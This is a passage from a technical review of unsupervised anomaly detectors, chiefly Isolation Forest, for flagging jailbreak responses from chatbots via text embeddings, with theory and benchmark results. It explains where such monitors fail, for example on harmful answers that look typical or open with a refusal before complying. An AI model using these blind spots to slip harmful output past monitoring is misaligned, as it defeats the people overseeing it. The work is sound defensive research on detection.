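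Donhauzer recommends combining a few randomly chosen coordinates in each cut, a compromise that Hariri and colleagues had already built into their algorithm. With 16 coordinates per cut, about 15% of paths would use a given coordinate instead of 1%, and a cut that included it would typically get about 2.1 of the 8.3 standard deviations. This could be a sensible setting for embeddings, but Donhauzer tested on two-dimensional examples and a small diabetes dataset, and checked which features the flagged patients differed on, not whether detection improved.

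Oblique cuts also make the forest sensitive to the scale of each coordinate. A coordinate with a standard deviation of 30 would dominate many of the weighted sums, just as it dominates distances. Hariri and colleagues themselves suggest that the standard forest would probably do best in the extreme case where nearly all the variation lies along one coordinate.

Rotating the data before building each tree has much the same effect. The cuts stay parallel to the axes, but the axes now point in random directions, so each new coordinate is a mixture of the old ones. Monemizadeh and Kiani (2025), in *Discrete Rotated Isolation Forest in High Dimensions*, compared the standard forest with an oblique one and two rotated ones. The second rotated forest builds its rotations from random matrices that consist mostly of zeros, which is faster. Their AUROC results for the datasets with the most columns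 were as follows:

| Dataset | Columns | Standard | Oblique | Rotated | Rotated, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 196 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Scene | 300 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Census | 500 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Madelon | 501 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

None of these gains is large, and a detector with an AUROC of 0.61 has little practical value. Madelon is an unfair test because half of its items count as anomalies, so the anomalies are not "few". An autoencoder is a neural network that learns a shorter description of the data from which it can reconstruct the original. Compressing the data with one raised the sparse version's AUROC from 0.61 to 0.64 on the census data, but left it at 0.52 on Madelon.

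### Random networks, neighbours and chosen cuts

Other variants don't use straight cuts, or don't choose them at random. *Deep Isolation Forest for Anomaly Detection* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, 2022) passes the data through 50 small, untrained neural networks with random weights and builds six trees on the output of each. A straight cut on the output corresponds to a curved one in the original data, so it can separate a point in the middle of a ring from the ring itself. The output also has far fewer coordinates than the input, which reduces dilution in that every cut now depends on many original coordinates. A difference on a single original coordinate may still get lost when the coordinates are mixed, as it does with oblique cuts.

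They also changed the score to include both the path length and how far a point lies from the thresholds it passes, since a cut through a dense region has points close to it on both sides. Because the score changed too, their results don't show how much of the improvement comes from the networks alone.

Nearest-neighbour isolation drops the trees. The method known as iNNE, which Cao and colleagues describe, draws a small subsample and puts a sphere around each of its points, just large enough to reach the nearest other point. Spheres are therefore small in dense regions and large in sparse ones. To score a response, the method finds the smallest sphere that contains it and compares its radius with that of the sphere around the centre's nearest neighbour:

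score = 1 − (neighbour's radius) / (own radius)

If the radii are 0.5 and 2, the score is 0.75. A response outside all the spheres scores 1. The final score is the average over many subsamples. Because the comparison is local, iNNE can find a response that is odd for its own neighbourhood but not for the collection as a whole, such as an unusually specific chemistry answer among many general ones.

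Every distance in iNNE uses all the coordinates, so it cannot miss the useful ones as a cut in Isolation Forest can. But useless coordinates add noise to every distance, unequal variance matters again, and when distances concentrate, the radii become nearly equal. In Cao and colleagues' survey, iNNE found every anomaly in two simulated datasets, with an AUROC of 1 on both, compared with 0.98 and 0.99 for Isolation Forest. But both datasets were two-dimensional, and the survey reports each method's best result after a search over its settings. Xu and colleagues also object that neighbour-based methods assume anomalies lie far from other points, which fails when anomalies form a cluster, as reused jailbreaks may.

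The remaining approach, and the most direct remedy for dilution, is to choose the cuts. At each step, *PIDForest* finds the division of each coordinate into intervals that best separates crowded regions from empty ones, then cuts the coordinate where this contrast is greatest. It scores a point by how empty its final region is, rather than by how many cuts it took to reach it. With the 50 noise columns added, its AUROC fell only from 0.840 to 0.829 on the mammography data, but from 0.876 to 0.751 on the thyroid data.

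The method also handles duplicate anomalies well. In a simulated set of 1,000 points that included 30 identical anomalies, it found them regardless of the subsample size, while Isolation Forest found them only when the subsample was small. This could help detect reused jailbreaks.

Choosing cuts doesn't help when the signal is spread across many coordinates, though, because a shift of 0.3 standard deviations leaves no visible gap on any of them. Because the algorithm looks for wide gaps, it may also choose meaningless ones. With 768 coordinates and a subsample of 100 responses, some coordinate will have a wide gap by chance.

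Xu and colleagues compared most of these approaches on the same data. Instead of iNNE they used LeSiNN, a simpler relative that scores a point by its distance to the nearest member of small subsamples. These are some of their AUROC results:

| Dataset (features) | Standard | Oblique | Chosen cuts | LeSiNN | Random networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page blocks (11) | 0.900 | 0.902 | 0.851 | 0.887 | 0.903 |
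| Exploits (197) | 0.745 | 0.840 | 0.797 | 0.816 | 0.858 |
| Backdoor (197) | 0.731 | 0.902 | 0.808 | 0.894 | 0.918 |
| R8 (9,468) | 0.853 | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.859 | 0.930 |
| Thrombin (139,352) | 0.905 | out of memory | out of memory | 0.912 | 0.913 |

The standard forest did nearly as well as the best variant on the sets with the fewest and the most features, so the number of features is a poor predictor of its performance. The number of informative features and how the features depend on one another matter more.

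On the backdoor data, which record attacks on a computer network, Xu and colleagues found a much larger gain from oblique cuts than Monemizadeh and Kiani did. Both teams used a version with 95,329 records, and their scores for the standard forest are close (0.731 and 0.74). With oblique cuts, Xu and colleagues report 0.902, a gain of 0.17, while Monemizadeh and Kiani report 0.75, a gain of 0.01. Differences in scaling the columns could explain this, since scaling affects oblique cuts but not axis-parallel ones. Different numbers of trees could also explain it. A published improvement may therefore not carry over to someone else's embeddings.

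R8, a set of news articles, is the only text collection in the table. Its 9,468 features are presumably word counts, so the result is weak evidence about dense embeddings. The improvement from 0.853 to 0.930 also looks less impressive when measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. That area, which is roughly the average share of flagged items that are anomalies, rose from 0.075 to 0.145. Only 51 of the 3,974 articles were anomalies, so even with the best variant, most flagged articles would be false alarms.

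Szalai and Horváth offer the most recent alternative. Their detector, RIFT, connects the points with a minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of links that joins them all. It then applies the one-dimensional path-length formula to these links instead of gaps, so a low total again marks an anomaly. This removes the ghost clusters, and the scores from the version that uses many small trees varied much less between random runs than Isolation Forest's did. However, RIFT's accuracy on ADBench, a standard collection of anomaly detection datasets, was only comparable to Isolation Forest's, so avoiding axis-parallel cuts did not by itself improve detection.

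## Why a typical-looking response cannot be isolated

Better cuts help only if the features differ between harmful and safe responses. For typical-looking jailbreak responses, that difference may be small. If harmful and safe responses had exactly the same distribution of features, no detector could tell them apart from those features, whether it used random trees, distances or a neural network. It is hard to judge how close real responses come to this extreme case.

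### The argument

1. The score depends only on the features. The detector's input is a vector, and its random choices, such as where to cut, have nothing to do with whether the response is harmful.
2. Harmful and safe responses have the same feature distribution. Every region of the feature space holds the same share of the harmful responses as of the safe ones.
3. The scores of harmful and safe responses therefore have the same distribution too. If 3% of safe responses score above 0.6, so do 3% of harmful ones.
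4. The true positive rate then equals the false positive rate at every threshold, and the AUROC is 0.5.

Giving every response the same score doesn't get around this, because *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2026) uses a definition of AUROC that counts a tie as half a win. Training a classifier on labelled responses doesn't get around it either, even with a million of them, because the classifier still computes its score from the vector.

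Harmful responses can look typical without satisfying the premise of equal distributions, though, because they can be concentrated in one part of the range that safe responses cover. Suppose safe responses are spread evenly from 0 to 1 on some feature, while harmful ones all lie between 0.4 and 0.5. Every harmful response has an ordinary value, but a detector that flagged everything between 0.4 and 0.5 would catch all of them with a false positive rate of 10% and an AUROC of 0.95.

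### How much partial overlap allows

The total variation distance (TV) measures how far two distributions are from being identical. *Generalized Bhattacharyya and Chernoff upper bounds on Bayes error using quasi-arithmetic means* (2014) defines it as half the total absolute difference between their densities:

TV(p, q) = ½ ∫ |p(x) − q(x)| dx

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap at all. As an example, take a detector whose only feature is whether a response is short, medium or long:

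| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Harmful responses | 40% | 30% | 30% |

The differences are 10, 0 and 10 percentage points, and half their sum is 10 points, so TV = 0.1. This is the largest gap between true and false positive rates that any rule based on this feature can achieve. For example, a rule that flags all long responses flags 30% of the harmful ones and 20% of the safe ones.

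In general, no detector can beat

true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, derive this from Le Cam's lemma, a statistical result which implies that a detector's two error rates always add up to at least 1 − TV. The AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. The inequality puts a triangle in the top left corner of that plot out of reach. Its two short sides have length 1 − TV, so its area is (1 − TV)²/2, and what remains is the upper bound:

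AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With TV = 0.1, the bound is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595. With TV = 0.3, it is 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.045 = 0.755.

The bound in this form comes from Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*. They studied how well a detector can distinguish AI-generated text from human writing, but their proof works for any two distributions, and *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) restates the bound for AI-generated images. Shapiro (1999) derived earlier upper and lower limits in *Bounds on the area under the ROC curve*. *Lower Bounds on Information Requirements for Causal Network Inference* (2021) quotes the upper limit as 1 − (1 − √(1−ρ²))²/2, where ρ measures how much the distributions overlap. This is the same formula with √(1−ρ²) in place of TV. Since √(1−ρ²) is never smaller than TV, the newer bound is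 at least as tight.

Sadasivan and colleagues also prove that for any distribution there is another for which the best detector reaches the bound exactly, but often the best detector falls short of it. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) applies to these curves, the best detector ranks values by how many times more common they are among harmful responses than among safe ones. In the length example, that ranking is long, then medium, then short, and its AUROC is 0.565, below the bound of 0.595. The best detector's AUROC is always at least (1 + TV)/2, because one of its thresholds has the full gap of TV.

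| TV | Best AUROC is at least | Best AUROC is at most | Most it can catch at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.755 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.995 | 91% |

The last column matters most to a company that has to review what its detector flags. To catch 90% of jailbreak responses while flagging 1% of safe ones, the company would need features that separate harmful and safe responses almost completely, with a TV of at least 0.89. Sadasivan and colleagues made this calculation for plagiarism.

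Measuring TV directly is very difficult with high-dimensional data, but the inequality gives a lower bound, since TV is at least as large as the gap between any detector's true and false positive rates. The random forest described at the start, which was trained on embeddings of labelled prompts, caught about 96% of jailbreaks and flagged 0.4% of harmless prompts on its best test set. TV was therefore about 0.96 or more on that test set, apart from sampling error. This result is for prompts, not responses, but it shows that embeddings can sometimes separate attacks from ordinary text.

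The same check would work for responses. If a classifier trained on labelled examples does well on the vectors where Isolation Forest fails, the vectors contain a difference that the forest misses. If the classifier fails too, there may be no difference, or a better classifier might still find one.

Ushio and colleagues offer another method, which estimates the best possible AUROC from soft labels, meaning the probability that each item belongs to the positive class. For jailbreaks, the people supplying these probabilities would read the responses, so the method would estimate the best AUROC possible from the full text, not from an embedding of it.

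### Worse than chance

Reversing a ranking turns an AUROC of 0.6 into 0.4, so the bound also sets a minimum AUROC. With TV = 0.1, no detector can score below 0.405, and with TV = 0, a detector's AUROC can differ from 0.5 only by chance. An AUROC far below 0.5 on a large test set is therefore evidence that the features differ and that the detector's ranking is reversed.

Isolation Forest can do this even in a very small example. Put one harmful response at 1.5 among safe responses at 0, 1, 2 and 3. The one-dimensional formula gives these expected path lengths:

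| Value | Response | Expected path length | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | safe | 1.92 | 0.60 |
| 1 | safe | 3.00 | 0.44 |
| 1.5 | harmful | 3.33 | 0.41 |
| 2 | safe | 3.00 | 0.44 |
| 3 | safe | 1.92 | 0.60 |

Central values take the most cuts to isolate here too, so the harmful response has the longest path. The forest flags the two safe responses at the edges first and ranks the harmful one last, which gives an AUROC of 0. k-nearest-neighbour detection also has an AUROC of 0. With k = 2, the harmful response is on average 0.5 from its neighbours, a smaller distance than for any safe response.

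The effect also occurs when a feature has more than five values. In the earlier example, safe responses are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and harmful ones lie between 0.4 and 0.5. A large forest fit on the safe responses alone gives longer paths to values nearer the middle, so a harmful response has a shorter path than only those safe responses that are even closer to the middle. On average, these are a tenth of the safe responses, so Isolation Forest's AUROC is about 0.1, while the best detector on this feature reaches 0.95.

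Reversing the scores would raise the AUROC to 0.9, but someone without labels would have no reason to reverse them. The reversed detector would also miss every harmful response that was unusual.

Nobody has proved an equivalent result for embeddings, but the same thing could happen to a response with a middling value on most coordinates. It would lie near the centre of the data, which is almost empty if the coordinates are independent. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) describes the typicality test, which flags points where the density is unusually high as well as points where it is unusually low. Such a test could catch a response that is unusually close to average. Isolation Forest has no mechanism for this because it always treats long paths as normal.

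### Topic, stance and frequency

A harmful response can look ordinary for several reasons, and they don't all satisfy the premise of equal distributions.

**Topic and tone.** A harmful answer and a harmless one may share a subject and a helpful, orderly style. If the embedding records little else, the premise nearly holds among answers on that subject. (Favourable and unfavourable film reviews pose a similar problem.) The premise holds less well across a whole collection. If harmful answers are mostly about a few subjects, such as chemistry and computer security, while safe ones are about everything, TV will be well above zero. A detector could exploit this difference, but it would be detecting the subject rather than the harm, so it would also flag harmless chemistry answers.

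Some harmful answers open with a refusal or a warning and then comply anyway. A feature that measures only how closely the opening resembles a refusal can't separate these answers from real refusals, so on that feature they may look exactly like typical responses if refusals are common in the collection. They may still look unusual in an embedding of the whole response, which also reflects what comes after the opening. Refusals are unusual in everyday traffic but ordinary in a set where nearly every answer is one.

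**Frequency.** Harmful responses can also be typical because there are so many of them, which violates Isolation Forest's assumption that anomalies are few. The premise may fail completely here, since TV can be as high as 1. In the earlier one-dimensional example with values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, suppose the first four are harmful answers and 10 is a refusal. The forest ranks the refusal as the most anomalous, so its AUROC is 0, although a classifier trained on labels would easily separate the two classes.

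Each cause needs a different remedy. If harmful responses are common in the training data, labels or checked training data would help, but new features would do little. When a harmful response matches safe ones in topic and tone, labels can't help if the features record only topic and tone. Detecting a harmful response that opens like a refusal requires features that cover the rest of the text.

### Impossibility theorems

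Out-of-distribution detection, which matches the one-class setting, means deciding whether an item comes from a different distribution than the training data. Several theorems show that it cannot work for every kind of anomaly, even when the anomalies' features differ from those of the training data.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that for practically every score, there are anomalies that are distributed differently from the normal data but have the same distribution of scores. Their proof relies on many different items sharing the same score. For example, a forest fitted on safe responses at 0, 1, 2 and 3 gives 0 and 3 an expected path length of 1.83, and 1 and 2 an expected path length of 2.5. If harmful responses take only the values 0 and 1, equally often, half of them get the shorter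 path and half the longer, just like the safe ones. The forest's AUROC is therefore 0.5, even though the total variation distance between the safe and harmful distributions is 0.5 and a detector that flagged 0 and 1 would reach an AUROC of 0.75.

This theorem proves that a blind spot exists, but it does not show that jailbreak responses lie in it. Zhang and colleagues conclude only that researchers have to specify which anomalies they care about before they can compare detectors.

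*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which extends a 2022 conference paper, proves that detection is not learnable from normal data alone if the anomalies can be anything at all. Under the paper's definition, detection is learnable if one algorithm, trained only on normal data, is guaranteed to get ever closer to the best AUROC available to it as the data grows, in every case under consideration.

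Suppose one attack produces harmful responses at 0 and 1, two of the four safe values, and another produces them at 2 and 3. The best possible AUROC for either attack alone is 0.75. But the training data consists of the same safe responses in both cases, so the algorithm has to use one ranking for both attacks. An equal mix of the two attacks has exactly the same distribution as the safe responses, so any ranking has an average AUROC of 0.5 over them. A detector that reaches 0.75 on one attack therefore gets 0.25 on the other, and training on more safe responses wouldn't change this.

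Overlap between harmful and safe values causes the problem here. Zhang and colleagues prove that overlap makes perfect detection impossible, but they find it implausible in the usual image tests, because a collection of animals and vehicles would never contain a house number, however large it grew. Overlap is more plausible for jailbreak responses, because an encoder compresses each text and may give a harmful and a harmless one nearly the same vector. Even without overlap, a theorem by Fang and colleagues rules out learning when the space of possible items is large and the algorithm chooses from a family of rankings with limited flexibility.

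They also find conditions under which detection is learnable, such as when anomalous images clearly differ from normal ones in both subject and style. Typical-looking jailbreak responses are close to the opposite case.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider such theorems too pessimistic, because detection works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, which roughly requires one guarantee for all cases, from non-uniform learnability, which lets the necessary amount of data vary from case to case. Several of the negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform requirement. This is a fair objection to reading the theorems as ruling out every practical detector, but it doesn't affect the argument from equal distributions, where no amount of data is enough.

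The theorems also don't apply directly to the unlabelled setting, because its training data includes some harmful responses. If the first attack added many responses at 0 and 1, a detector could detect that these values had become more common, but it couldn't distinguish an attack from a popular harmless question. Isolation Forest would tend to score these values as more normal than before.

### The choice of representation

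The central, harmful response in the five-value example moves from last place to first if the scale is stretched so that 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3 become 0, 1, 11, 21 and 22. Its expected path is then 2.18, compared with 2.43 for the values at the edges and 2.55 for the other two, and the AUROC rises from 0 to 1. The stretch preserves the order of the values and loses no information, because it can be reversed.

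Le Lan and Dinh prove a general version of this for detectors that flag points of low probability density. Even if such a detector uses the exact density, a reversible change of representation can alter the density of the points in almost any way, including reversing their ranking by density or giving them all the same density. The theorem doesn't cover Isolation Forest, because it doesn't estimate a density, but the stretched scale shows that path lengths have the same weakness.

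Unlike Isolation Forest, a classifier trained on labels should give the same classifications before and after a reversible change of representation, given unlimited data, because the labels belong to the responses, not to their numerical representations. Such a change also leaves TV the same, so it doesn't alter the limit on the best detector, but it does change how close Isolation Forest comes to that limit.

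Le Lan and Dinh conclude that users of such a detector should state their assumptions about what counts as unusual. With text, choosing an encoder makes much of that assumption, because the encoder determines which responses are far apart. Developers generally train encoders to capture overall meaning, not harmfulness. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism of detectors that rely on a classifier's features. If the classifier has only learned to tell cats from dogs, there is no reason to expect its features to reveal that an image shows neither.

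Some encoders may well place harmful responses far from safe ones, and Isolation Forest would work with those encoders. But identifying which encoders to use requires labelled examples, which a detector trained without labels was supposed to avoid.

### What could restore a difference

The best reply to the argument from equal distributions is that it holds only for a fixed set of features. Embedding two groups of responses can only reduce the total variation distance (TV) between them or leave it unchanged, so groups that look identical as embeddings may be easy to tell apart as texts. A richer embedding, or a separate measurement of whether the response gives usable instructions, might recover some of the lost difference.

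The prompt can also help. "Yes, that should work" is harmless after a question about baking bread and harmful after a question about hurting someone. The response has the same vector in both cases, so a detector that uses only the response cannot separate them, but one that also uses the prompt might. The internal states of the model that wrote the response might help too, since they can carry information that an embedding of the finished text leaves out.

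Extra features never lower TV, so they never make the best possible detector worse, but they can easily make Isolation Forest worse through dilution. It would therefore be better to give the forest a few well-chosen features alone than to append them to an embedding with hundreds of coordinates.

Chakraborty and colleagues suggest pooling several texts from the same source, for example to tell whether a person or a program writes a social media account's posts. Even if single posts barely differ, TV between collections of posts approaches 1 as the number of posts grows, unless the two distributions are identical. In the example with short, medium and long responses, the best AUROC is 0.565 for one response, about 0.7 for ten independent responses from the same source, and about 0.96 for a hundred.

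Pooling requires more texts when the difference is small, since the number needed grows with 1/TV². Going from TV = 0.1 to 0.01 would take about a hundred times as many. Pooling also assumes that all the responses in a batch are of the same kind. That might be true of an account used only for attacks, but not of a user who asks for one harmful answer among a hundred ordinary ones.

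## Benchmarks on text embeddings

Several research teams have compared Isolation Forest with other detectors on embeddings of emails, text messages, tweets, news, film reviews and encyclopedia entries. The data contains no jailbreaks or chatbot responses, so the results concern text in general. They are still useful because running several detectors on the same vectors helps show whether a failure comes from the detector or the embedding.

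### How the benchmarks work

*TEXT-ADBENCH* (Xiao and Fan, 2026) turns eight labelled text collections into twelve datasets by treating some classes as normal and others as anomalous. In DBpedia14-3, for example, the normal texts are Wikipedia descriptions of athletes, and the anomalies describe companies, schools, artists and office holders. The benchmark embeds each text in 33 ways, with models ranging from GloVe, an older method that gives every word one fixed vector, to OpenAI's embedding models. It runs ten detectors on each embedding.

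The detectors train only on normal texts, which is called the one-class setting. In the film-review dataset IMDB, for instance, all 25,000 negative reviews are in the test set. Anomalies make up between 12% and 62.5% of the test sets, far more than in most real traffic. This high share does not distort the AUROC, because the anomalies never enter the training data.

In *TAD-Bench*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors in the unlabelled setting. They took six datasets of spam, fake news and offensive language, with 641 to 4,969 texts each, and removed most of the anomalies, so that the rest made up 2.9% to 4.5% of the texts. They then fitted the detectors to all the remaining data, anomalies included, using eight embedding models.

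*NLP-ADBench* (2024) returns to the one-class setting, using eight datasets and embeddings from BERT (a 2018 language model) and OpenAI. Its main finding is that ordinary anomaly detectors running on embeddings beat methods that process the text end to end. It highlights the combination of OpenAI's embeddings with LUNAR, a neural network that builds on nearest-neighbour methods.

Besides k-NN, the baselines here are local outlier factor (LOF) and a one-class support vector machine (SVM). LOF compares the density of points around a text's embedding with the density around its neighbours. The one-class SVM learns a curved boundary around the training data and treats texts outside it as anomalies.

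### Results with clean training data

These are Xiao and Fan's AUROC results, averaged over all 33 embeddings. The DBpedia row also averages over five datasets, each with a different normal class.

| Dataset | Normal texts / anomalies | Isolation Forest | k-NN | LOF | One-class SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | one kind of entry / four other kinds | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Reuters | two business topics / other news | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
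| SMS spam | ordinary messages / spam | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Enron | emails from two accounts / from many others | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| SST2 | positive / negative film-review sentences | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 20Newsgroups | 19 discussion groups / "for sale" posts | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| IMDB | positive / negative film reviews | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Web of Science | psychology abstracts / six other fields | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
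| Average of all 12 | | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

(The Isolation Forest value for Reuters is the average of the full results. The paper's summary table has 0.81, apparently a typing error.)

Isolation Forest comes last in every row, although on Reuters and 20Newsgroups the gap to LOF is negligible. Choosing the best embedding for each dataset, which would require labels, raises Isolation Forest's average to 0.81, but k-NN then averages 0.91.

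Of the ten detectors, only ECOD had a lower average than Isolation Forest, at 0.63. Like Isolation Forest, ECOD uses one coordinate at a time, measuring how extreme a text is on each. This may explain their low averages, since such methods can miss a signal spread over many coordinates. The evidence is mixed, however, because in *TAD-Bench*, under default settings, ECOD had a higher average than Isolation Forest on each of the six embeddings with at least 1,024 coordinates.

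### Embedding or detector?

A language model produces one vector for each token (a word or part of a word). Pooling then turns these into a single vector for the whole text, for example by averaging them or keeping only the last one.

On DBpedia14-3, with averaged BERT vectors, Isolation Forest had an AUROC of 0.729 and LOF had 0.964. Xiao and Fan also tested embeddings from a version of LLaMA-2 with contrastive training, which pulls two encodings of the same text together and pushes different texts apart. With those embeddings, Isolation Forest's AUROC rose to 0.911 and LOF's to 0.995. Isolation Forest misranked about two thirds fewer pairs of normal and anomalous texts than it did with BERT, but still about 19 times as many as LOF.

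BERT and LLaMA-2 differ in many ways, so this comparison doesn't show what made the embedding better. With LLaMA-2 and the last token's vector representing the text, contrastive training alone raises Isolation Forest's AUROC on DBpedia14-3 from 0.689 to 0.911. Pooling, the way token vectors are combined into one, can matter just as much. Switching from the last token's vector to the average raises AUROC from 0.675 to 0.903 with a contrastively trained LLaMA-3 but lowers it slightly with LLaMA-2, so neither pooling method is better for every model.

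Averaging over all twelve datasets gives a fairer view of the two effects:

| Embedding (coordinates) | Isolation Forest | k-NN | LOF | One-class SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe (300) | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| BERT, averaged (1,024) | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| LLaMA-2, contrastive, last token (4,096) | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| OpenAI, large (3,072) | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

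Replacing BERT embeddings with those from OpenAI's large model raises Isolation Forest's score by 0.09 and k-NN's by 0.18. Replacing Isolation Forest with k-NN on the OpenAI embeddings raises the score by 0.16. The choice of embedding and the choice of detector matter about equally, and a better embedding does not make up for a weaker detector, since LOF with BERT scores higher than Isolation Forest with OpenAI's large model.

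Dilution could explain part of this, since Isolation Forest is closest to k-NN when there are only 300 coordinates. But the gap is wider with 3,072 coordinates than with 4,096, so it doesn't depend on the number of coordinates alone.

To show how regular their results are, Xiao and Fan hid half of the AUROC values for each dataset and predicted them by multiplying one number for the embedding by one for the detector. The predictions were off by only 2.5% to 7% on average, so an embedding that helps one detector usually helps the others too. The error was smallest on IMDB, where most of the values are close to 0.5 and therefore easier to predict. It was largest on SMS spam, where the ranking of the detectors changes with the embedding.

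### Spam reverses the ranking

Isolation Forest does much better in the unlabelled setting. The next table gives Cao and colleagues' AUROC results under default settings, averaged over the six embedding models with at least 1,024 coordinates.

| Dataset | Anomalies | Isolation Forest | k-NN | LOF | One-class SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email spam | 146 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| SMS spam | 144 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
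| COVID fake news | 53 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| LIAR2, false statements | 62 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Hate speech | 124 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| OLID, offensive tweets | 21 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Average | | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.67 |

Isolation Forest and k-NN have the same average only because k-NN does so badly on SMS spam. Without that dataset, k-NN would average 0.71 and Isolation Forest 0.64.

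On SMS spam, Isolation Forest still beat k-NN with all eight embedding models after a search for better settings, by 0.06 to 0.39. The difference was small with BERT (0.63 against 0.57), clear with Llama (0.75 against 0.54), and largest with OpenAI's large model (0.56 against 0.17), where k-NN's ranking was mostly reversed. On email spam, Isolation Forest's big advantage was over LOF. With the same OpenAI model and default settings, it scored 0.90 and LOF scored 0.40.

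Cao and colleagues found that spam messages form compact clusters in the embeddings because they share features such as web addresses, phone numbers and odd spacing. Clustered anomalies can make one another harder to detect, an effect called masking. k-NN is prone to masking when a cluster has more than k members.

If masking is the cause, k-NN should recover when no spam is in the training data. Both benchmarks use the same collection of text messages and the same three OpenAI models, so we can check:

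| OpenAI model | Isolation Forest, clean training | Isolation Forest, mixed data | k-NN, clean training | k-NN, mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada-002 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.32 |
| 3-small | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| 3-large | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.17 |

k-NN does recover, and overtakes Isolation Forest, whose own results change far less and in no consistent direction. The two teams used different settings and different samples of the messages, so this isn't a perfectly controlled comparison. But k-NN's AUROC differs by about 0.5 with all three models, which is too much to put down to such details.

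k-NN can also fail on spam without masking. In Xiao and Fan's tests with clean training data, k-NN had an AUROC of 0.24 and Isolation Forest 0.79 on averaged vectors from LLaMA-2 without contrastive training. The spam must have been closer to ordinary messages than ordinary messages were to one another, but it presumably had extreme values on enough coordinates for random cuts to isolate it.

Smaller subsamples should reduce masking in Isolation Forest. A default subsample of 256 contains about seven of the 144 spam messages. Cao and colleagues tried subsamples from 2 to 256, but on the same six embeddings the best settings they report raised the average for SMS spam only from 0.66 to 0.67. Switching to iNNE, which isolates points with spheres instead of trees, brought a bigger improvement. With the ada-002 embedding, its AUROC on SMS spam was 0.80 under default settings and 0.89 after tuning.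 Once tuned, iNNE had the highest average of the eight detectors with every embedding. However, a user without labels couldn't tune it this way.

### Film reviews and other typical-looking text

Negative film reviews mixed in with positive ones are a good test of detecting anomalies that look like typical text. The two kinds share a subject and much the same style, and differ mainly in the writer's opinion. This test has been common for some time. *ADBench* (2022) used negative reviews from Amazon and IMDB as anomalies, and also took its vectors from neural networks.

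On IMDB, where the task is to tell negative reviews from positive ones, the average AUROC of the ten detectors Xiao and Fan tested lies between 0.44 and 0.56, depending on the embedding. On DBpedia14-3, where the anomalies differ from the normal texts in subject, the average exceeds 0.90 for 23 of the 33 embeddings. Isolation Forest alone ranges from 0.63 to 0.93 on DBpedia14-3, but only from 0.42 to 0.55 on IMDB, which is too close to chance to be useful with any of the embeddings.

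The embeddings do contain information about sentiment. With OpenAI's large model, k-NN reached an AUROC of 0.73 on IMDB, while Isolation Forest reached 0.52. By the overlap bound, an AUROC of 0.73 requires a total variation distance of at least about 0.27 between positive and negative reviews. Isolation Forest's near-chance result is therefore due more to the detector than to the embedding. SST2, which consists of single sentences from reviews, is somewhat easier, and with the same embedding k-NN reached 0.81 and Isolation Forest 0.61.

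Xiao and Fan also tested anomaly detection without embeddings. They showed a language model 100 normal texts and asked it to rate how anomalous others were. On smaller samples of the data, Mistral-7B scored 0.73 on IMDB and 0.82 on SST2, both sentiment datasets, while k-NN on embeddings from a Mistral model scored only 0.55 and 0.54. A language model can therefore detect differences in opinion that barely affect the distances between embeddings. This isn't reliable, however, since Llama-3 scored exactly 0.50 on IMDB, as it would if it rated every review the same. On the five DBpedia datasets, k-NN did better, scoring between 0.85 and nearly 1, while Mistral's ratings scored between 0.45 and 0.57.

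Isolation Forest can also do poorly when anomalies differ from the normal texts in topic rather than opinion. In 20Newsgroups, the anomalies are "for sale" posts, and the normal texts come from 19 groups on subjects as different as religion and computer hardware. Isolation Forest averages only 0.54 there. The normal texts cover so many subjects that an advertisement for a used computer doesn't stand out.

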